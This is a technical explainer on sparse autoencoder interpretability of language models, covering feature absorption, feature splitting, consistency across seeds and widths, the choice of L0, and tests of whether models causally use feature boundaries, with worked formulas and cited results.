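A feature can miss a word for reasons other than absorption, so Chanin and colleagues built a metric that requires several kinds of evidence. They first account for ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, for example, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase l, which together cover the concept. To find such groups, they train $k$-sparse probes and keep adding features as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.

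Next, they collect the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which every feature in the group is silent. For each word, they estimate how much ablating each active feature would hurt the model's answer. They count the word as absorbed if the most important feature has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

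$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with the letter that the probe gets right}}$$

Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, though they report that a fairly wide range of values works about equally well. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out words on which the main feature still fires weakly and words whose letter information is spread over several narrow features.

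The metric also works only in some layers because it relies on ablation. Around layer 18, Gemma 2 2B moves the letter information from the word's position to the answer's position. After that, ablating a feature at the word's position has little effect, so the metric would detect no absorption even if the SAE had plenty.

A later version avoids this problem. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, explain, the benchmark SAEBench replaces the ablation with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. For feature $i$, one can write the contribution as a share of the activation's own component in that direction:

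$$\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

This works at any layer and takes less computation. But it shows only where the SAE puts the letter information, and no longer shows that the model uses it.

With the original metric, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The derivation fits both trends, since a wider dictionary has more room for features as specific as "short", and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of activating fewer features.

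Relaxing the sparsity reduces these misses but adds false positives. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. The best balance varied by letter, and no SAE matched the dense probe's average F1.

These results all come from spelling, where the concept is exact and each letter has many common words whose features can absorb it. This makes absorption easy to demonstrate, but the rates may not be typical of concepts such as sarcasm or deception.

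### Training an SAE to keep the general feature

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing the objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a set of nested dictionaries together, like Russian dolls. The smallest might use the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on. The reconstruction part of the loss adds up the errors of all of them:

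$$\sum_{m}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" and the "short" feature comes later. On "short", the small dictionary has to rebuild $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ without the narrow feature. Its squared error is 2 if the general feature is silent and 1 if it fires. Absorption would add 1 to the error and save about 0.59 in the sparsity penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$, so firing gives a lower loss unless $\lambda$ is large. Absorption would not add this error if the small dictionary also contained the narrow feature, so the method depends on general concepts being learned earlier in the order than specific ones.

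On artificial data, an ordinary SAE's general features stopped firing when their more specific concepts appeared, while those of a Matryoshka SAE, which has the nested design, stayed active. Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

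Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than the alternatives but slightly less accurate reconstructions. That seems like a good tradeoff for someone who wants to use individual features as classifiers.

Two 2026 papers propose further remedies. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts patterns of co-occurrence in the training text and reports less absorption on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. *C²R* adds a penalty that makes features behave more consistently across the inputs in a training batch. On Gemma 2 2B, its absorption rates for the rare letters Q, J and X were below 10%, no worse than for common letters such as S and C, which is evidence against the worry that the penalty would neglect rare concepts. The rank correlation between a letter's frequency and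 its absorption rate was 0.40, so if anything absorption was higher for common letters. With only 26 letters, this is weak evidence that frequent cases are at more risk.

Some authors use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which the specific features disappear and only a general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this would be cheaper. They suppose that $k$ related concepts, such as apple and pear, are present together. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct everything. A single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

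$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

For two fruits with $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. This kind of absorption leaves the general feature intact and removes the apple feature, so the analyst would find that feature missing rather than silent.

### Features that miss text like their own examples

The spelling experiments start from a concept and look for inputs that fit it but don't activate its feature. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test starts from the feature instead, so no one has to name the concept. A language model writes texts that imitate the feature's activating examples, and the test can reveal whether the feature stays silent on them.

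They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for all ten of a feature's new texts at once, which gave more varied texts than separate requests did. They left out any description of the feature because, in early trials, adding automatic descriptions, which were sometimes too general, made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

The main test started with 10,000 features sampled from an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A feature stayed in the test only if 15 activating examples could be found in 2 million tokens and at least 90% of those examples still activated it when cut down to short snippets. That left 2,061 features. Most had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range.

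The 1,347 clearly interpretable features are the ones in this group with a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. A high description score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will fire on a suitable passage. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

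Bad writing explains few of the new texts' failures to activate their feature. Human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating examples, and 16 were texts written for an unrelated feature. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one failed text "unrelated".

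The check doesn't show why the features were silent, though. A sensitivity below 50% would require either very extensive absorption or some other cause. If absorption made a feature for S words miss one word in 50, the feature would still fire on about 98% of suitable texts.

The feature may follow a narrower pattern than people can see in its examples, as with the feature that fires on "don't stop" but not on "stop" in general. An annotator might judge a new text indistinguishable from those examples because she hasn't noticed the detail that matters. In that case, the mistake is in the human idea of the concept, not in the feature. To tell this apart from a real failure to recognise the concept, the analyst could train a dense probe on texts that do and don't activate the feature and look for a consistent difference. If the missed texts differ from the others in some simple way, the narrower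 pattern is the better explanation.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Average scores were between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fired. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, so preventing absorption doesn't seem enough to stop the decline.

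The filters removed 51% of the features at 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the surviving groups may differ in ways other than size, which makes the comparison between sizes imperfect. The filters also favour common features that need little context, and rare features could behave better or worse.

### Yellow shovels

A feature can also go silent on a word when only the words around it change. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so we might expect the features that fire on "shovel" to keep firing on it in "yellow shovel", along with some extra ones for the colour. Bolik and colleagues tested this in the second of their two experiments, with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They again used the frame "This is a …" and compared the features active on the noun with and without the adjectives.

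If $S_0$ is the set of features that fire on the noun alone and $S_k$ is the set that fires on it after $k$ adjectives, the lost-feature rate is

$$\frac{|S_0\setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

The numerator is the number of features in $S_0$ that are missing from $S_k$. For example, if 50 features fire on "shovel" and 35 of them still fire on it in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%. The measured rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose with more adjectives and often in later layers too.

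SAEs can do better than this when the data are simple. On artificial activations made by adding independent directions together, Bolik and colleagues found that wide enough SAEs mostly kept the features of each part when they combined two. (A TopK SAE can't in general pass this test, since any new feature must displace an old one.)

It isn't clear how many of the lost features were about shovels, because the experiment counts every feature that fires on the noun. One of them might respond to any word that directly follows "a", and that feature *should* go silent when "yellow" comes in between. Lost features also had slightly lower description scores than those that survived, so some may never have had a clear connection with the noun. Repeating the measurement with only features that fire on the noun across many sentences would give a better estimate of true misses.

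Bolik and colleagues looked for the silent features in earlier layers by applying the same SAE to those layers' activations. In the middle layers, about 60% of the silent features had been active at some earlier point, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers. So in many cases the model had computed something that would have activated the feature, but the SAE no longer detected it at the layer where the researchers looked.

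Bolik and colleagues also examined the scores before the cutoff. Among lost features that had been active earlier, about 80% scored close to zero on the noun, and few scored strongly negative. They take this as a sign that the signal had been removed from that position rather than suppressed.

Near-zero scores don't rule out absorption, however. In the derivation above, the general feature's score on an absorbed word is $1-\delta$, which is 0 when absorption is complete. The negative component in the encoder then cancels the positive one, so the score is the same as if neither were there.

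Bolik and colleagues have another reason to doubt that absorption is the main cause. Matryoshka SAEs should suffer less from absorption, yet their lost-feature rates followed much the same pattern as those of other designs. This is reasonable evidence, but the Matryoshka SAEs were all trained on Gemma 3 models and the other designs on GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so differences between the models could have hidden a difference between the designs. Comparing a Matryoshka SAE with another design on the same layer of one model would be more convincing.

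They also think interference alone is unlikely to explain so many losses. The cause is still unknown, and several mechanisms may contribute. But if a feature fires on a noun in one sentence, its failure to fire on the same noun in a slightly longer sentence is probably weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Silence and encoded absence

A silent bridge feature also doesn't mean that the model represents the absence of a bridge. For that, some part of the model would have to respond to the absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this encoded absence and studies it in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

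Their example is a network that tells dog breeds apart. It can recognise an Irish setter partly by features that setters have, and partly because the picture doesn't contain the snout of another breed, such as a Sussex spaniel. A neuron can do this with a positive weight on the setter's features and a negative weight on the spaniel's snout. With weights of 1 and −1, it behaves as follows:

| Setter features | Spaniel snout | Score before the cutoff | Output |
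|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Present | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Present | −1 | 0 |

The neuron's firing in the first row depends on the snout being absent, so it carries information about that absence. Its silence is much harder to interpret, because the output is 0 in the other three rows for three different reasons.

Looking only at strong activations would miss the snout, since the images that activate the neuron most don't contain one. Hesse and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that make the score before the cutoff as low as possible, and taking pictures of other breeds and finding which parts count against "Irish setter". Both methods test for active inhibition, because a concept that is merely absent when the neuron fires could be irrelevant to it, as tax law is to a bridge feature.

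The absorbed "starts with S" feature fits their definition, with $\mathbf{s}$ as the setter features and $\mathbf{t}$ as the snout. Its encoder gives a lower score when "short" is present, so the feature detects something like "starts with S and isn't *short*". Here, though, the negative weight is in the SAE. Gemma 2 2B still represents "short" as beginning with S and uses that information to answer, so the model itself doesn't exclude the word.

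Searching ordinary text for the lowest score wouldn't reveal this exception. The last row of the table would require the word "short" without an initial S, which never occurs, and in the simple derivation both "short" and an unrelated word such as "table" score 0. Changing the activation could separate them. The analyst would take the decoder direction of the "short" feature, remove its component along the "starts with S" probe, and then remove the part of the activation on "short" that lies along the remaining direction. In the simple case this turns $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ into $\mathbf{s}$, and the general feature's score rises from 0 to 1. If the activation on "table" is at right angles to both $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$, it has no part along that direction, so its score stays at 0.

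## Would another dictionary draw the same boundary?

An analyst whose bridge feature misses some bridges could train another SAE on the same model. The new SAE might have a bridge feature with different gaps, several narrower features, or no bridge feature. The model hasn't changed, so any difference comes from the SAE. The cause could be the SAE's width (the number of features it has), how many features can fire at once, or its random starting weights.

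### Feature splitting

The smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 1 million features, one of which is for San Francisco. In the SAE with 4 million features, two features replace it, and in the one with 34 million, eleven do. This is called feature splitting. The new features point in similar directions to the old one, but each covers something more specific. An analyst who took the best single match for "San Francisco" from each SAE might get the whole city from one and a small part of it from another.

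Larger SAEs also have features with no counterpart in the smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones in the two larger SAEs, but nothing related in the same area of the smallest.

It is harder to tell how many features disappear. A critic of the paper found that only 7 of the 22 safety-relevant features listed for the smallest SAE had related features among those listed for the largest. But the published lists were selections from millions of features, so the largest SAE may have unlisted matches for the other 15.

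Chanin and colleagues detected splits, such as the one between capital and lowercase L, from the jump in F1 when a $k$-sparse probe gained a feature. Suppose the lowercase feature fires on every word beginning with "l" and on nothing else, and a share $s$ of the concept's words begin with a capital. The lowercase feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1-s$. Adding a perfect capital-L feature raises F1 to 1, a gain of

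$$1-\frac{2(1-s)}{2-s}=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

If 10% of the words begin with a capital, the gain in F1 is 0.053. Chanin and colleagues saw gains of 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases of splitting, while F1 for the letter N hardly changed. Their cutoff of 0.03 would miss a piece that covered less than about 6% of the words. A gain doesn't prove that the concept has split, because the second feature might only help the probe cancel false alarms, so the analyst still has to look at what that feature fires on.

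Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. It does less harm than absorption, because the analyst can usually find the pieces and combine them.

### Same data, different seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and called a feature "shared" if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

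Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features looked like good concepts. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. An analyst with only the second SAE might never have thought of the citation concept.

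The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or let more of them fire, and it rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of shared features can grow even as their share falls. The 42% shared on Pythia is about 13,800 features, while the 30% shared on Llama is about 39,300. The models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, but a larger dictionary could well add both features that recur and features that don't.

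Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They also pair up the features of two SAEs, but they report the average similarity of the pairs. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a decoder direction in one SAE and $\mathbf{w}'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner among the other's $F$ features, the score is

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

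TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

The 0.80 is an average cosine across feature pairs, not the share of features that the SAEs have in common. If 42% of feature pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 58% had a cosine of 0.65, the average would be 0.78, but only 42% would pass the 0.7 threshold. So the two studies' measures could give very different numbers for the same pair of SAEs.

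The SAEs also seem to have differed, though. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as wide as those Paulo and Belrose used on Pythia, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. That is a fair way to show what is possible, but it makes 0.80 a poor guide to the agreement an analyst will get from an SAE that someone else tuned for another purpose.

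The two studies also differ on which SAE designs are more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than ReLU SAEs. Tuning each design separately may explain the difference, though neither study tests this.

Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem. Suppose that no two combinations of $k$ features in a dictionary add up to the same activation. If the dictionary rebuilds a suitable set of examples perfectly, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must have the same features, apart from their order and scale. But the theorem uses $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples, which is about $10^{363}$ examples for a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. SAEs trained on far less data may still learn the same features, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

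In their tests on artificial data, when an SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, its best matches with those directions averaged 0.95, but two such SAEs averaged only 0.77 with each other. The spare features gave each run several good ways to represent the same direction, so disagreement between two SAEs is weak evidence that either has missed it.

### Which features recur?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing under a different seed, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The average chance was about 75%, but relatively few features were near that figure. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

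The unstable features tended to be rarer, firing on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more often to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect of frequency in their TopK SAEs, where the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners and the most common had 0.96.

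Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features, because those fire rarely, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

They don't regard the unstable features as noise, because those from different runs occupied much the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the full activation space. They attribute the instability to each run finding different axes within that subspace, as two maps of one city might use grids at different angles. This is plausible, but the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's. A subspace that large can hold many different features, so a shared subspace is much weaker evidence for a particular concept than a shared feature.

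### Matching directions and matching boundaries

These comparisons mostly use the features' directions, and two features with similar directions can still fire on different inputs. For example, the seven features that cover the circle of weekdays each fire within about 26° of their own direction. If another run learns the same seven features rotated by 26°, each has a cosine of about 0.90 with a feature from the first run. That is well above the 0.7 threshold, but the matched features share only half of the arc on which each one fires.

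The opposite can happen when one concept implies another, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain. Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the direction for "bridge" and $\mathbf{g}$ the direction for "Golden Gate Bridge", with strengths $z_b$ and $z_g$. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

$$z_b\mathbf{b}+z_g\mathbf{g}=(z_b+\lambda z_g)\,\mathbf{b}+z_g\,(\mathbf{g}-\lambda\mathbf{b})$$

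Each side describes the activation with two features. Because the bridge is present whenever the Golden Gate is, the features on the right fire on the same inputs as those on the left. But if $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\lambda=2$, the two Golden Gate directions have a cosine of only 0.45. Someone comparing directions would count them as different features even though their boundaries are identical.

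The analyst can avoid both errors by running the two features on the same new passages and counting the passages where only one fires.

### The wrong number of active features

The analyst or the SAE's designer also sets L0, the average number of features that fire on a token, either directly or through the sparsity penalty. Researchers often treat L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active features mean a less accurate reconstruction. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0 are wrong because they make the SAE learn mixtures of concepts.

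Suppose that 30% of bridge passages also involve a river, that rivers rarely come up elsewhere, and that the SAE can afford only its bridge feature on these passages. Let the bridge direction $\mathbf{b}$ and the river direction $\mathbf{r}$ have length 1 and be at right angles. If the feature adds $\mathbf{b}+\varepsilon\mathbf{r}$ to the reconstruction, the average squared error is

$$0.7\,\varepsilon^2+0.3\,(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

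The error is lowest, at 0.21, when $\varepsilon=0.3$. A pure bridge direction has an error of 0.30, so training favours a bridge feature whose direction includes some of the river direction. If the encoder learns a similar mixture, the feature will fire more readily on bridges over rivers than on bridges over roads.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in artificial data with 50 directions, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE limited to five active features learned mixed directions and had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. In a smaller example, they started training from the correct solution and set L0 only slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and the directions still moved towards mixtures.

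When two concepts rarely occur together, a feature for one can also acquire a negative component of the other. In the paper's example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component of Harry Potter. An L0 that was too low affected every feature, while one that was too high also produced mixtures but left many features correct.

These mixtures reduce reconstruction error, so SAEs trained with different seeds could all learn the same one. Their agreement would then make a distorted boundary look reliable.

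In a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when features share parts of the same concepts. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active features, and $k$-sparse probes also did best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

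An L0 of 200 may be right on average, but it isn't necessarily best for every concept. Chanin and colleagues found that letter features in Gemma 2 2B had their highest F1 at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. The two studies used different SAEs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others, and they recommend their measure mainly for ruling out bad settings.

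### Are there basic units to recover?

Even if different SAEs divide San Francisco differently, one of them might be closer to how the model divides it. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs can show which one is. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and atomic (its features couldn't be broken down further).

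One test of completeness inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the inserted features improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace existing features that behaved similarly. A test of whether features are atomic trains a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE often broke down a large SAE's features into combinations of features from a smaller one. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite from earlier work, a feature for Einstein divides into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

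Leask and colleagues advise researchers to look for canonical units by other methods or choose an SAE size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations, but don't claim that they are the model's own list. On this view, a boundary always belongs to a particular dictionary, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model *really* has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

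Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think there may be a better answer. In their theory, each activation is the sum of a few "atomic" features from one fixed set. Small SAEs blend atoms that often occur together, and they call these blends molecules. Larger SAEs should separate them, starting with the most common atoms, provided that L0 is appropriate. More precisely, if $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is present and the atoms are in order of frequency, their theorem says that a good SAE with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ when

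$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. Common atoms are therefore safe, and rare ones may not be.

The theory predicts that many features will persist as SAEs grow, that SAEs trained on different data will share features, and that general features lost through splitting will return in large enough SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features to test these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers.

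About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing how strongly features fired instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.

The most striking evidence for the third prediction comes from features for text beginning with "a". These are the recall figures for the general "a" feature at three widths:

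| Text begins with | 512 features | 2,048 features | 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" replace the general feature in most of those cases. An analyst who trained only that SAE might conclude that the model's concept is oddly narrow. In the largest SAE, the general feature is back alongside the specific ones.

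Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, rather than from width. The largest SAE allowed 128 active features at a time, while the two smaller ones allowed only 32. When the researchers raised the limit in the smaller SAEs to match, the dip in the general feature disappeared. Their suggestion fits the argument of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

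They suggest that the features for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in San Francisco may likewise point in similar directions because each one includes the same San Francisco atom. If so, a weaker sparsity penalty should separate that atom from the rest. In one of their embedding models, the median cosine between features for two-letter beginnings such as "ap" and "ad" fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest SAE. Nobody has yet reported the corresponding test on the San Francisco features.

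I find these results encouraging for the theory, but they are far from establishing it. "Many features should persist" is a loose prediction, and it isn't clear how low the 70% would have to fall to count against the theory. The theorem guarantees much less. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number guaranteed to persist grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. The experiments also cover only embeddings, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg leave tests on a language model's internal activations to future work.

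The sceptical results are also compatible with some stable units. SAEs trained from different seeds can differ in thousands of rare features but share the common ones, and a meta-SAE may be splitting features that are combinations of more basic units. Gerasimov and colleagues offer some practical support for this view. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features.

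### Reporting a boundary across dictionaries

In the meantime, the analyst can measure how much her bridge boundary depends on her choices. Three seeds, three widths and three values of L0 would give her 27 SAEs. In each one, she would use labelled passages to choose a bridge feature, or a group of features if the concept has split, and set its threshold. She would then run all 27 SAEs on new passages and report, for each passage, in how many SAEs the chosen feature or group fires above its threshold.

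If all 27 SAEs have the feature fire on a passage about a suspension bridge, the passage falls inside the boundary regardless of these settings. If only 14 do so on a passage about a viaduct, she shouldn't use any one of them to say whether the concept covers viaducts. If those 14 are all the narrower SAEs, splitting is a likely cause, and she may have missed a piece of the concept in the wider ones. If the result changes from seed to seed at the same width and L0, the boundary depends on the initialization.

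Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs, along with how often the features fire. Frequency matters because a rare bridge feature is less likely to recur than a common one. Existing public SAEs may not be enough to measure this agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement within that collection doesn't show what other seeds would produce.

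Even if all 27 dictionaries agree, they could share an error, because sparsity can encourage each of them to absorb the same famous bridge into a narrower feature, leaving a gap in the general bridge feature. The analyst should therefore run a dense linear probe on the same passages. The probe can have other faults, but it has no sparsity penalty to encourage this gap.

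## Does the model use the boundary that the feature marks?

If all 27 of the analyst's SAEs agree with the dense probe about which passages concern bridges, she knows that the activations contain this information and that some features track it, but not whether the model uses it. One layer could separate bridges from tunnels without any later layer using the difference. To find out, she has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

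### Information that the model doesn't use

If a later step computes its answer only from the activation's component along a direction $\mathbf{u}$, a concept stored at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ has no effect on the answer, even though a probe could read the concept perfectly.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether features that encode truth also influence the answers of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and had it reply "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

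They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did, so someone who looked only at the probe would have wrongly concluded that the probe-only features mattered more to the model's answers.

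The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features do influence the answer, but removing them pushed the model towards "False" rather than towards the correct answer.

### Steering, ablation and attribution

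To set feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$, a researcher runs the model as far as the SAE's layer, measures how strongly the feature fires, and replaces the activation with

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\left(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Steering typically sets $c$ to a high value, and ablation sets it to 0. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the remaining layers then run as usual.

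Ablating every active feature takes a separate run for each one, so researchers often estimate the effects first. They choose two possible next tokens, $a$ and $b$, and take the difference between the model's raw scores for them, $\ell_a-\ell_b$. The feature's attribution is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_a-\ell_b)$$

The last factor is the slope of that difference as the activation changes. Attribution assumes that the slope stays the same down to an activation of zero, which can be false. If a later unit's response grows until the feature reaches 1 and then levels off, the feature has an attribution of zero when it fires at 3, even though ablating it would remove the whole response. In case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects.

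In one of those case studies, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. How strongly a feature fired was a poor guide to its effect, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. When the model had to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

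Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a feature can matter for one question and not for another about the same person. The analyst therefore has to specify the task when asking whether the model uses a boundary.

### The addition feature

Claude 3 Sonnet's addition feature is a good case for this question because its boundary is precise. It fires on functions that add, even indirectly, but not on functions that multiply.

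Templeton and colleagues found two kinds of evidence that the model uses the boundary. When the model had to execute code involving an addition function, the addition feature had one of the ten strongest attributions. They also asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies its inputs, called with 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2, but with the addition feature set to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

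The choice of 1 and 2 matters because with 2 and 2 both operations give 4. The explanation also makes it less likely that steering only shifted the answer by one. Together, these results are good evidence that later layers use the feature's decoder direction as a signal meaning something like "this function adds".

Steering experiments are much weaker evidence about the boundary, because they test the decoder direction and the boundary comes from the encoder. The addition feature is inactive on the multiplication code, so $f_i(\mathbf{x})=0$ and the edit adds $c\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$. The encoder affects this edit only by supplying the maximum that sets the scale. If a worse encoder missed half of all additions and fired on some subtractions, the same edit would still produce the answer 3.

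Attribution does depend on the encoder, because it includes the feature's actual strength. But that test used a clear case of addition. A function that multiplies by repeated addition would be more revealing. If the feature fires weakly on that function and the model uses the firing as evidence that the function returns a sum, ablating the feature should make the sum a less likely answer. If ablation makes no difference, the weak firing probably doesn't matter for this task.

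### Steering beyond the normal range

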